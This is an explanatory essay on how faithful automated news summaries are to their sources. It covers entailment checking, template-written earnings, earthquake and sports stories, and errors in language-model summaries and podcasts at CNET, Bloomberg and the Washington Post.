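# Source faithfulness in automated journalism and what it means for evaluating summarizing agents

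## What does it mean for an automated news summary to be faithful to its sources?

Automated journalism is the production of news text by software. In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began publishing company earnings reports that a program assembled from a data feed. News organisations later used language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, to condense articles that journalists had written. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports on publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy whose AI systems now research, write and fact-check the news.

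Automated journalism software turns existing material into new text. The text is faithful to its sources if they support everything it states. Factual accuracy is a different property, which depends on whether the text agrees with the world. Distinguishing the two helps identify what to fix. If the text departs from a correct source, the software needs fixing, but if it faithfully repeats a source's error, changing the software won't help.

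### Claims and the test for support

An article is too much to check all at once, so checkers split it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that can be checked on its own, such as a figure, date, quotation or attribution. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines it as an "indivisible minimal fact" and requires that it make sense without the sentences around it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts an attribution as a fact about what someone said. This rule matters a good deal for news because it means that "The chief executive expects sales to double" can be checked today, whatever happens to sales.

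Splitting text into claims is less precise than these definitions suggest. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. A sentence about an athlete's medal at the 1986 European championships can stay whole or become three claims (the medal, the venue, the date). The percentage of unsupported claims therefore depends partly on the splitting method, so percentages from different methods are hard to compare.

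Once the checker has a claim, it applies the entailment test, in which a person or a language model judges whether a passage is enough to establish the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) expresses this test simply. A passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree to the statement "According to P, s".

The running example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the passage never gives his age, because the test allows simple arithmetic. The claim "He was 25 years old" can't be tested as it stands because it doesn't specify who "he" is or when he was 25, so the checker first has to write out the full meaning from the context. A claim's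 evidence span is the exact words in the source that support it, and an unsupported claim is one that the source contradicts or does not contain.

Evaluators can choose how much inference to allow. Rashkin and colleagues discuss the claim that the three *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total, where the source passage gives only the three separate running times. The sum is right, but the reader must already know which films make up the trilogy. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a stricter standard, instructing a model judge to accept only what the source supports directly or "trivially" entails, and to mark doubtful sentences as unfaithful. Reasonable checkers could disagree about the running-time claim. Rashkin and colleagues are firm, though, that the test does not assess whether the source is true, and they leave the source's quality to a separate measurement.

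### One sentence, three ways to go wrong

This sentence about an invented company shows why that separation matters: "Harrow Mills reported second-quarter net income of $56 million, up 12 percent from a year earlier."

Suppose the sentence comes from a data feed that lists earnings of $56 million for this year and $50 million for last year. The sentence is faithful to the feed because both its claims follow from those figures. It would still be false if someone had mistyped a digit and the company actually earned $46 million this year, a fall of 8 percent.

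Suppose the feed contains the correct $56 million figure but nothing about last year. A language model adds "up 12 percent" anyway, either from an old figure in its training data or by a lucky guess. The resulting sentence is true, but nothing in the feed supports the 12 percent increase.

Or suppose the source is the company's press release, which gives both figures correctly and then mentions that $10 million of the profit came from selling a warehouse. Excluding the sale, profit fell. Every claim in the sentence passes the entailment test, but the reader still comes away thinking that business is good.

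Researchers have found real examples of the last two. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. In one of their examples, a program dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article. They call this a factual hallucination, and they are willing to accept such additions when the background knowledge improves the summary. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), on hospital records, takes a more cautious view because unsupported information makes a system less transparent, whether or not it is true.

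For news, the warier view seems right. An editor who compares a summary with its article can see that a claim isn't in the article, but can't tell whether it is true without further research. In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the additions from outside the article were wrong. That figure describes models from 2020 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but editors still have the same difficulty checking additions.

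A summary can mislead through omission even when all its text is copied from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 16 programs that summarize by copying sentences or parts of sentences from an article. Human annotators found at least one problem in 30.3 percent of 1,600 summaries, though at most 5 percent had an error of the kind an entailment test would catch. Many of the rest were merely confusing, such as those that used "he" without showing who was meant. But 4.9 percent misled readers in other ways, often through the choice of sentences. One summary of an eating contest could leave readers believing that football players and wrestlers had won it. A summary like that will pass an entailment test on single claims, so faithfulness in the sense used here is a minimum standard and doesn't guarantee a fair account.

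### Three kinds of system, and what "the source" is in each

A template system fills prewritten sentences with values from a data feed according to fixed rules. For the AP's automated stories, analysts at the data company Zacks Investment Research first build a feed of the numbers the AP has requested, drawing on regulatory filings, share prices and press releases. A program called Wordsmith, from the company Automated Insights, then assembles the story. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how much editors had to specify in advance. A reporter can sense when a result is far from what analysts expected, but the program has to be given an exact range. Such measures determine its wording and whether a miss goes in the headline. A guide from Columbia Journalism School reprints a typical story, on Apple's January 2015 results. Profit was $3.06 per share and the average analyst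 estimate was $2.60, so the story included a sentence about surpassing Wall Street's expectations.

The source here is the record in the feed, which Zacks, Automated Insights and the AP can look at. Readers have less access. According to White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, each story links to Zacks and to an explanation of the process. A reader who doubts a number can check the company's own filing, but that is the source of the feed, not the feed itself. The AP could compare every story with the feed, and at first it checked them all. Colford had announced these checks in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, with spot checks to follow later. By 2015 most of the stories went out without an editor's review.

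A language model that rewrites a supplied article works from much plainer material. At NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, a journalist pastes an article's address into a tool before publication, and an OpenAI model returns a short bulleted summary and three possible headlines. Journalists must then review the summary "line by line", according to a developer quoted in Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) reports that the BBC planned a similar process for its 2025 public pilot, with a single approved prompt and a journalist editing every output.

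Here the source is a single article on the same page as the summary. This arrangement is the easiest to check, because any reader can compare them in a minute or two. Readers can't see the interviews and documents behind the article, however, and if the reporter got something wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error.

In agentic summarization, a language model chooses its own searches, opens sources, takes notes and writes the summary over many steps. The AI company Anthropic defines such agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A deep research system is an agent that produces a long report citing many web pages.

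When an agent writes the summary, "the source" could mean the pages it opened, the notes it made from them, or only the pages the finished report cites. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice matters. In one case it traces, a search tool summarized several pages about a new office of the US Space Force and added a commitment to share data that none of the pages contained. A second agent copied the commitment into its notes, and the final report repeated it with links to real articles. The report's claim was faithful to the agent's notes but not to the articles it cited.

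Readers can check the cited articles unless a paywall blocks them or the page has since changed. Only the operator, the person or company that runs the system, has the log of what the agent retrieved. Even with every link, checking a summary is tedious. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a careful reader's main effort goes into tracing which passage supports which sentence.

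### From a question to a cited report

Suppose an editor asks an agent how the country's flour millers did last quarter. The agent splits the request into smaller questions and sends them to a search engine, which returns titles, addresses and short excerpts. It then opens a few of the pages, perhaps the Harrow Mills press release and a trade magazine article. A page it doesn't open can't contribute anything, even if it would have contradicted the others.

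In the next step, extraction, the system copies out the passages that seem useful or condenses the page, because web pages are long. One of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, MS-Agent, cuts each page off at 50,000 characters before a small model summarizes it. The agent then takes notes, usually in its own words and with the page's address. A normal note would be "Harrow Mills profit up 12 percent, press release," so the warehouse sale may already have been left out at this stage.

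The agent writes the report from the notes. In larger systems, several agents search and take notes while an orchestrator directs them and puts the final text together. The orchestrator may never see an original page. In TrajectoryKit, another of the tested systems, it receives only its research agents' answers and summaries of individual pages.

Citing means attaching a link or number to each sentence that needs one. Some systems do this as they write, while Anthropic's research tool uses a separate agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Hirsch and colleagues compare the whole chain to the children's game of telephone, in which each player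 hears only the previous player's version.

### Format, link and freshness checks

An operator can run a few simple checks on the output of this chain, but none of them compares a claim with the content of its source. A format check confirms that the output has the required form, such as the right headings or a citation in every paragraph. A link check requests each cited address and records whether a page comes back. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores a link 1 if it returns readable content and 0 if the request ends in an error, a timeout or a block. A freshness check tests whether each source is recent enough, for example no more than thirty days old.

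Operators like automated link checks because they are cheap and nobody has to read anything. Onweller and colleagues extract the citations from a report and test the links with code that uses no language model and can run over thousands of reports.

Having people check summaries is expensive by comparison. When Hirsch and colleagues had people judge whether sentences were faithful and properly cited, each sentence took about ten minutes, at $35 an hour. With two people per sentence, as in their study, checking a hundred-sentence report would take 33 hours of work and cost nearly $1,200. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the founder of RuntimeWire, an American outlet, fed a conference transcript into his AI newsroom and had a published story about six minutes later, less time than one annotator needed to judge one sentence.

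### Why journalism is a good place to look

Most machine-written summaries are hard to study because few people see them. A report that a manager orders from a deep research system, for example, goes to the manager and perhaps a few colleagues. Automated news is public, so anyone can compare it with its sources, and some readers know the facts first-hand.

In March 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* published an automated report of a nonexistent wildfire in Ventura County, California. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, saw the story and alerted the paper, which removed it and, in a correction, blamed a system error in data from a federal fire centre. SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) suggests that the system had confused Ventura County with Valencia County in New Mexico, where a fire had broken out that day.

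Corrections to AI summaries are valuable because they often help locate the error. Roush (2025), in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*, relays a *New York Times* report that the financial news company had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries in the first three months of 2025. In one case, an article about new tariffs was right but its summary got the timing wrong, so the error arose in the summarizing.

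The record is incomplete, with individual cases but very few error rates. The AP editor in charge of the earnings stories told Nieman Reports that automation had reduced errors, but declined to give exact figures. The record also depends on somebody noticing an error and the newspaper acting on it. In the same week as the imaginary fire, the *Bee*'s software reported several earthquakes that had never happened, based on false alerts from the US Geological Survey. The survey quickly withdrew the alerts, but when SFist checked, the stories were still online without a correction, and their links led to pages the survey had deleted.

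## How did template-written earnings, earthquake and sports stories go wrong?

Everything in a template story comes from a prewritten sentence, a value in a data feed, or a rule that connects the two. When a story is wrong, an editor can usually trace the error to one of these. That makes template systems a good place to start, even though many newsrooms have since moved on to language models.

### The AP's earnings program

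Before automation, AP journalists wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge of business news, told Colford at the launch that software could raise this to 4,400. White reported that the program was producing more than 3,000 by January 2015. In 2017 Nieman Lab reported more than 3,700, many of them about small companies that had never received much attention.

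When a company publishes its results, analysts at Zacks enter the figures in the feed. Wordsmith retrieves them and produces a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. It selects sentences based on whether the company made a profit, beat analysts' expectations and did better than a year earlier. Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the project, worked out these criteria beforehand with her colleagues and the developers. The story then goes out on the AP's wire, which supplies newspapers and websites.

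The hard part is thinking of the questions beforehand. Patterson told Nieman Reports that an editor's list of variables may be missing something, no matter how long it is.

The AP spent months testing the drafts and found what Patterson called "a fair number of errors", which the developers fixed by changing the program. Patterson told White that by January 2015, nearly all the remaining errors came from someone entering a wrong number at the start. Later in 2015, she said the AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm.

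It's less clear how much more accurate the stories became. Automated Insights said in a press release, reprinted by Poynter (2015), that the automated stories contained "far fewer errors" than manual ones, but the company was describing its own product and gave no figures. Patterson used the same phrase in her interview with White, but the AP also had a stake, since it had invested in Automated Insights. In the Tow Center's *Potentials*, a chapter of the Columbia guide to automated journalism, Ferrara put the error rate at about 7 percent before automation and about 1 percent after it.

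Even if those rates are accurate, the number of wrong stories rose from 21 a quarter (7 percent of 300) to 30 (1 percent of 3,000). The Tow Center also found that a web search for corrections to the automated stories returned thousands of results, though many were probably copies of the same correction on different newspapers' sites. Most of the corrections concerned small matters, such as where a company was based or when its quarter ended.

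### Netflix and the missing division by seven

One of the errors was large. On 23 June 2015, Netflix (2015) announced a seven-for-one stock split, giving shareholders six additional shares for each one they held. A split lowers the price of each share without changing the company's total value. Trading at the new price was set to begin on 15 July, the same day Netflix released its second-quarter results.

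An automated AP story had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* recounts that the story compared earnings of 6 cents per share with a forecast of 32 cents. But Netflix had split each share into seven, and the 6 cents was for a new share while the 32 cents was for an old one. The forecast was equivalent to about 4.6 cents per new share, so Netflix had beaten it.

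The same mistake appeared again in the story's claim, quoted in Business Insider's *Humans*, that Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". The price had gone from around $700 on Tuesday to around $98 on Wednesday because Netflix had split each share into seven. A 71 percent fall to $98 implies a January price of about $340, which must have been the price before the split. That equals about $49 per new share, so the stock had doubled.

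Both statements would pass an entailment test with the feed as the source, because six is less than 32 and $98 is 71 percent below $340. The input values were wrong because nobody had adjusted the older ones for the split. Patterson said it was wrong to blame automation for this kind of error: "If the data's bad you get a bad story."

The program seems partly at fault. According to Nieman Reports, Wordsmith had no warning for anomalies, so it didn't hold the story for an editor. A plausibility check, such as stopping any story after a one-day change of more than half, would have caught the overnight fall from $700 to $98, which is 86 percent.

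The range must be chosen carefully. If the AP had stopped every story where earnings were more than four times the forecast, or the forecast more than four times earnings, it would have caught the 2015 error, where the forecast was about five times the earnings. But it would also have stopped the AP's *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* a year later, which correctly reported earnings of 9 cents against a forecast of 2 cents. Unusual numbers are often the news, so a range check should send a story to an editor, who can decide whether to publish it.

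Checking a second feed would have been more precise. OCC's *Netflix, Inc* (2015), a notice from the clearing house for American stock options, gave the ratio and date of the split on 29 June. A program that looked up recent splits before comparing per-share figures could have divided the pre-split ones by seven. The AP's own technology writer, Michael Liedtke, made the comparison correctly the same day. He used forecasts from FactSet, another data company, and reported that Netflix had beaten them by two cents a share.

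His story also needed a correction. It had placed the split in the previous week, according to Liedtke in *Correction*. So a human reporter could also get the split wrong, though he reported the earnings correctly.

The AP corrected the automated story, but Nieman Reports found that uncorrected copies remained on AP customers' sites. Netflix split its stock again in November 2025, this time ten for one. The next automated earnings story, the Associated Press' *Netflix* (2026), used a forecast of 55 cents per share, which is consistent with the split. Either the program now has a rule for splits or someone at Zacks adjusted the data.

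### Correct numbers and missing news

Some of the complaints about the AP's automated stories were about omissions rather than wrong figures. On 1 August 2017 the sportswear company Under Armour announced a restructuring that included layoffs and would cost $110 million to $130 million, and its stock fell 10 percent that day. The business journalist Max Frumes, quoted in Roush (2017), said the AP's automated story mentioned none of this. A template can report layoffs only if the data feed has a field for them and someone has written a sentence that uses it.

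Roush (2018), in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, reports a similar complaint from Telaria, a small video advertising company. Telaria had restated part of its revenue in February 2016, and an AP story then reported a 30 percent fall. Andrew Posen, the company's head of investor relations, accepted that the story wasn't incorrect but said it compared figures calculated in different ways. The stock dropped 15 percent, and Posen had to explain the episode to his board. This is only Telaria's account, and the company had an obvious reason to blame the coverage.

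As with Netflix, a rule compared two numbers that weren't comparable. But a range check wouldn't help with Telaria, because small companies' revenue does sometimes fall by 30 percent. The feed would need a field marking restated figures, and the template would need a rule to mention the restatement or leave out the comparison.

### An earthquake from 1925

The *Los Angeles Times* has a program called Quakebot that writes short reports from US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake alerts. It copies the time, place and magnitude into a template and saves a draft, which an editor can publish with one click. The program is useful because it is fast. Its developer, Ken Schwencke, once felt the ground shake at 6:27 in the morning and had the story online at 6:30.

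On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925. The USGS website handled the revision properly, but according to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the email software misread the year as 2025 and at 4:49 pm sent subscribers an alert for a new earthquake.

The Washington Post's *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017) reports that the *Times* had a story and a tweet out at 4:52. At 4:55 the paper updated the story to say that the report was wrong. By then, quite a few people had noticed that nobody had felt the large earthquake reported near Santa Barbara.

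It is unclear whether an editor reviewed the story before publication. The Washington Post describes automatic publication, while a *Times* spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post (*No LA Earthquake LA Times Robot Journalist Reported 1925 Earthquake News 2017*). If an editor did review this one, they had about three minutes and missed that the date in the email's subject line was eight years in the future.

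The fault was a wrong timestamp, and a date check would have stopped the story. The program could have checked that the earthquake happened within, say, the past hour. In 2017, an earthquake dated 2025 would have failed that check, but so would one dated 1925, so the check would have worked even if the USGS software had kept the right year.

This check catches only wrong dates, and Quakebot had made a different mistake two years earlier. In May 2015, seismic waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan reached instruments in Northern California, and the automatic system misidentified them as local earthquakes of around magnitude 5. Quakebot wrote up three nonexistent earthquakes, and the Tow Center reports that an editor published the stories without confirming that the earthquakes had happened. The dates were current and the magnitudes were ordinary for California, so neither a date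 comparison nor a check for plausible magnitudes would have caught the errors.

A second data feed could have exposed the false alarms. The Tow Center suggests counting tweets, since people who feel an earthquake post about it almost at once. A USGS account that tracked the word "earthquake" recorded zero tweets per minute for the false alarms and 56 for the real earthquake off Japan. Such a check needn't take long. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake hit the Napa Valley in 2014, the first tweets came minutes before the official alerts. Counting tweets would work less well for small or remote earthquakes that hardly anybody feels, so an editor would still have to decide about those.

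The USGS warns in its alert emails that no seismologist has reviewed the information, CBS News notes. The agency accepts some false alarms because stricter standards would hold back reports of real earthquakes, according to its errata page. That is a sensible choice for an emergency service, but it leaves users to check the alerts, and the *Times* told iMediaEthics that Quakebot posts relied on the USGS alone.

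After the 2017 error, the agency promised to change its software, and a USGS official told iMediaEthics that a person would now confirm such alerts. In December 2025, another fault led the automatic system to report a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. According to Reuters' *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, people in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop and take cover.

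### Mascots without names

In August 2023 the *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper owned by the Gannett chain, ran a report on a boys' soccer game in which Worthington Christian beat Westerville North 2-1. Duffy's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* reproduces the opening sentence, which had WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT where the winners' mascot belonged and a matching placeholder for the losers.

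The program came from Lede AI, a company that grew out of a ten-person newsroom in Ohio. It was a template system, though some coverage, including Futurism's *USA Today Newspapers AI-Generated Sports Stories*, described it as generative AI. In On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Jay Allred, its co-founder, explained how it worked. Scores come from a service called ScoreStream, where fans often enter them. The program sorts each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a comeback, then picks sentences a person wrote for that scenario and fills in the names and numbers.

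The custom code Allred's team had written for Gannett had bugs. One left a field's name in the text instead of its value. Another produced two opening paragraphs with the same information in slightly different words. Gannett paused the program in all the local markets that were using it.

A format test would have stopped the mascot error by searching the finished story for double brackets and blocking publication if it found any. Such a test is among the easiest to write, but Lede AI evidently had none in place for its largest launch.

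But the test would not have shown whether the score was right. If a fan had typed 1-2 instead of 2-1, the report would have named the wrong winner in a correctly formatted sentence. Allred said the stories were accurate "as long as the data is accurate". The AP ran into this problem when it began automating college sports. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the project was harder than Ferrara had expected because coaches often enter the game statistics and nobody checks them strictly.

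The missing mascot was embarrassing but did little harm, because any reader could see the mistake. A wrong score is harder to spot, since only readers who already know the result will notice it.

### Repairing the rule and spreading the error

An editor who finds a mistake in a template story can reproduce it by running the program again with the same data. This is an advantage over language models, which can word the same material differently each time. The developer can then change the rule or sentence that caused the mistake, which improves every later story. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, worked this way when it used a similar program to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Nieman Reports found that most of the early drafts had errors, usually because a value appeared in the wrong part of the text. Editors marked up the drafts, and the developers corrected the code instead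 of each profile.

However, somebody has to notice the mistake first. Readers made fun of Lede AI for the phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind", which Allred said a person had written. His company deleted it from the database, but it had been there for years. The host of On the Media found that phrase or similar ones in more than 140 articles that Allred's own newsroom published in 2023.

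The AP's program still has a small fault of this sort. Its template for company forecasts includes the phrase "in the range of", which made sense for Apple's forecast of $52 billion to $55 billion in 2015. Netflix gives a single figure for its next quarter, so the Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) states that the company expects revenue "in the range of $12.86 billion". The January story had the same fault. A rule for single-figure forecasts would fix it for every company.

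Feeds are harder to repair because the newsroom doesn't control them. Even a template system that works perfectly will copy a false value into every story that uses it, and customers may publish those stories before anyone notices. The stories can stay published after the source withdraws the value. In May 2015 a USGS seismologist quickly deleted the reports of nonexistent earthquakes, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers.

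The false earthquake stories in the *Sacramento Bee* in March 2026 had a similar history, except that this time the USGS had visibly removed its own pages. According to SFist, the newspaper's programs published dozens of posts a day, one for every wildfire or earthquake notification. Rechecking the links a few hours after publication would have revealed the missing pages and given an editor good reason to take the stories down.

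## What went wrong when newsrooms published text written by language models?

Unlike a template system, a language model composes each sentence as it goes. It can misstate a date that was right in the source or add an opinion nobody expressed, and there is no faulty rule for a developer to fix.

The programs that publishers have launched since 2022 differ mainly in what material the model worked from and whether anyone read the result before publication. CNET's model started from an outline, Bloomberg's from a single article, the Washington Post's from a selection of articles and Politico's from an archive.

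### CNET's explainers and the $10,300 mistake

CNET, an American technology news site, began using a language model in November 2022 to write basic explainers about personal finance, such as "How to Cash a Check Without a Bank Account". In a statement the following January, CNET said it had published 77 of these stories, about 1 percent of its output over the period. Editors generated an outline, then expanded and edited the model's draft. CNET did not mention in the statement any article or document for the model to summarize.

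CNET first ran its AI-written stories under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over the byline to learn that software was involved. When other outlets noticed, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo promised that an editor with "topical expertise" had fact-checked every story. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) identified three mistakes in one of the stories she highlighted, an explainer on compound interest.

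The explainer included a formula, which in standard notation is:

balance = P × (1 + r/n)^(n × t)

The explainer told savers that they would "earn $10,300" in one year on a $10,000 deposit at 3 percent interest, compounded once a year. They would actually earn $300, because the $10,300 balance includes their original $10,000.

The multiplication was correct, so an editor who rechecked it would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in the word "earn". The next example had the same problem. *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles* (Fogden, 2023) reprints CNET's correction, which gives the true earnings in that example as $304.53. The same deposit earns that amount if the bank adds interest daily, since $10,000 × (1 + 0.03/365)^365 = $10,304.53.

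The error about car loans could have done more harm, because it was easier to believe. Borrowers owe interest only on the part of the loan they haven't repaid yet, but according to the explainer, someone who borrows $25,000 at 4 percent will pay "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". On a five-year loan with monthly payments of about $460, the interest is roughly $916 in the first year and $2,625 in total, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year.

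The explainer also claimed that one-year certificates of deposit, savings accounts that lock money away for a fixed term, compound only once. Futurism found one at Chase Bank that compounds daily. CNET's staff then found a fourth error. The model had confused the annual percentage rate with the annual percentage yield, which includes the effect of compounding.

*CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023), citing The Verge, reports that CNET reviewed all 77 stories and corrected 41 of them, or 53 percent. CNET said only a small number needed substantial correction. The minor problems included transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague wording. A handful of stories also had sentences that closely resembled other people's published work. Either the plagiarism checker had missed them or the editor hadn't used it properly.

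These were mostly failures of factual accuracy. An entailment test needs a source, and CNET's editors apparently had none to compare the drafts with, so they had to know the subject or look up each claim. Checking an explainer this way is a lot of work, which reduces the benefit of producing it quickly, its main appeal.

CNET paused the tool in January 2023. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) reports that by June CNET had a policy against publishing stories written entirely by an AI tool. CNET was still exploring AI for outlines and explanatory content.

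### Bloomberg's 99 percent

On 15 January 2025, Bloomberg began adding three AI-written bullet points to new stories by its own journalists, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. The model summarizes the finished article, which appears in full directly below the bullet points.

The Washington Times (2025) used a Google search to find at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had taken down. One summary contained the false claim that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Another lacked attribution for its information about when tariffs would start. On 29 March, Roush relayed a higher count from *The New York Times* of at least three dozen.

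Bloomberg answered that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards", in a statement Siegler quotes in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*. The implied failure rate of 1 percent is the lowest any of these publishers has given for a large program. The number of failed summaries depends on how many Bloomberg produces.

Bloomberg's statement mentions "thousands of articles each day". Company profiles put the number at more than 5,000 (Celent, a research firm) and more than 6,000 (Cision, which sells public relations software). If every story had a summary, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 50 to 60 substandard summaries a day. Not every story has one, but even 1,000 summaries a day would mean ten failures. Over the 74 days from the launch to 29 March, the total would be 740 failures at 1,000 summaries a day and 3,700 at 5,000.

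Bloomberg had corrected about 36 summaries, but that count can differ from the number that fell short of editorial standards. A summary can fall short by being clumsy or leaving out an attribution, and an editor may not think that deserves a correction. Journalists may also catch a bad summary before it appears, and some errors go unnoticed.

Bloomberg's 99 percent figure implies far more failures than the 36 in its public corrections. If those had been the only failures among 5,000 summaries a day, the success rate would have been about 99.99 percent, and Bloomberg would presumably have said so. The quoted statement doesn't explain who judged the summaries or how many they read, so it's unclear how Bloomberg arrived at 99 percent.

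Bloomberg told the *New York Times* that journalists have "full control" over whether a summary appears, before and after publication. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff disputed this and said they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. Both accounts could be partly true if journalists can remove a summary but rarely see it before readers do because the newsroom prioritizes speed.

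Bloomberg kept the summaries. It has since added a tool that condenses recent news about a company into bullet points, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg expands GenAI summary options on Terminal*. A reader who doubts one of those points may have to search several articles, which takes longer than checking a single story.

### Apple's alerts and summaries that editors check

Bloomberg can at least take down its own mistakes, but in December 2024 Apple's phone software put a false alert under the BBC's name. The software, which was condensing news alerts, made it appear that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of an insurance executive in New York, had shot himself. Techdirt's *Apple Has To Pull Its “AI” News Synopses* describes the false alert and Apple's decision to withdraw the feature, which was still off when Siegler wrote about Bloomberg's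 troubles a few months later.

Other publishers have an editor check AI-written text before publishing it. *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2025) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* puts three "Key Points" on some stories, with a note to readers that an AI tool based them on the article's text and an editor checked them. This seems sensible, and the *Journal* has avoided a public embarrassment on Bloomberg's scale. But the note doesn't include an error rate, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the editor.

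*Business Insider* tried having AI draft whole stories under human editors. By December 2025 it had published fewer than a dozen, one of which needed a minor correction. That is too few to estimate an error rate.

Length probably matters too. After testing several AI tools, Columbia Journalism Review recommended that journalists use them only for short summaries. It warned that summaries of around 500 words may lack important facts and advised against publishing them.

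Human review also has to cover everything readers see, including the byline. In September 2026, while a reporter was on her honeymoon, the local news site Cleveland.com put her name on a story she hadn't written or read. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, notes that the site later moved the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools and has staff review the output. The site called the byline an error but didn't say whether a person or a program had added it.

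### The Washington Post's failed scripts

A model has far more room for error in a podcast script than in three bullet points. On 10 December 2025 the Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", a feature in its app that builds an audio briefing around each user's reading history. Listeners can change the topics and choose a pair of synthetic hosts that say "um" and pause as human hosts do.

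Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, described how an episode is made to Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*. One language model turns a Post article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the assembled episode. She doesn't mention a human editor. In a note in the app, the Post advises listeners to "verify information" against the source material, but this advice doesn't suit people who chose to listen because they didn't want to read.

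Within 48 hours, Post staff had found mispronounced words, misattributed quotes and invented quotes, according to four people cited in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025). The model also added commentary, for example by presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. If the second model checked every script, as Kattleman said, it did not stop these errors.

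The Post's internal tests had given it reason to expect trouble. Across three rounds, testers marked between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts as unpublishable, according to results Tani (2025) obtained for *‘Iterate through’*.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with Bloomberg's much lower 1 percent. The Post wanted the longest possible list of problems, so it told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and some of the failed scripts may have been acceptable. Testers also judged each script as a whole, so a single bad sentence could make it fail.

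Longer texts are more likely to contain an error, even when the error rate per claim is the same. Suppose a script makes 30 claims (the Post hasn't published the actual number) and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.96^30, or about 29 percent, so 71 percent of scripts would contain an error. With the same error rate per claim, only 12 percent of three-claim summaries would contain one. Length can explain part of the gap between the two programs, but even 12 percent is far above Bloomberg's 1 percent. The rest could come from stricter testers, harder material or a worse system, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

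The Post's reviewers wrote that "further small prompt changes are unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcast with a label warning of possible errors, and said it would work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

A Post spokesperson defended this as the normal way to develop a digital product, in which a company designs a prototype, tests it publicly as a beta version and launches it fully only if customers like it. There was also some evidence of demand, as a senior product executive at a rival organization told Tani that users often ask for personalization.

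Many in the Post's newsroom were appalled. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wrote that it was "truly astonishing that this was allowed to go forward at all". Some staff thought a human journalist would lose their job over such mistakes. The union pointed out that the paper corrects errors in its articles and asked why it should accept a lower standard for a piece of technology.

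The newsroom seems to have the better argument. A beta label is reasonable for an app that sometimes crashes or mispronounces a name, because the user can tell when this happens, but a listener can't hear that a quote is invented. The reviewers' doubts about further prompt changes also weaken the case for fixing the scripts after release without a more substantial redesign.

Personalization also makes errors harder to correct. Thousands of readers see the same mistake in a newspaper article, and one of them may complain. An episode made for a single listener may never reach anyone who would notice the error, and a correction on the website won't reach the person who heard it.

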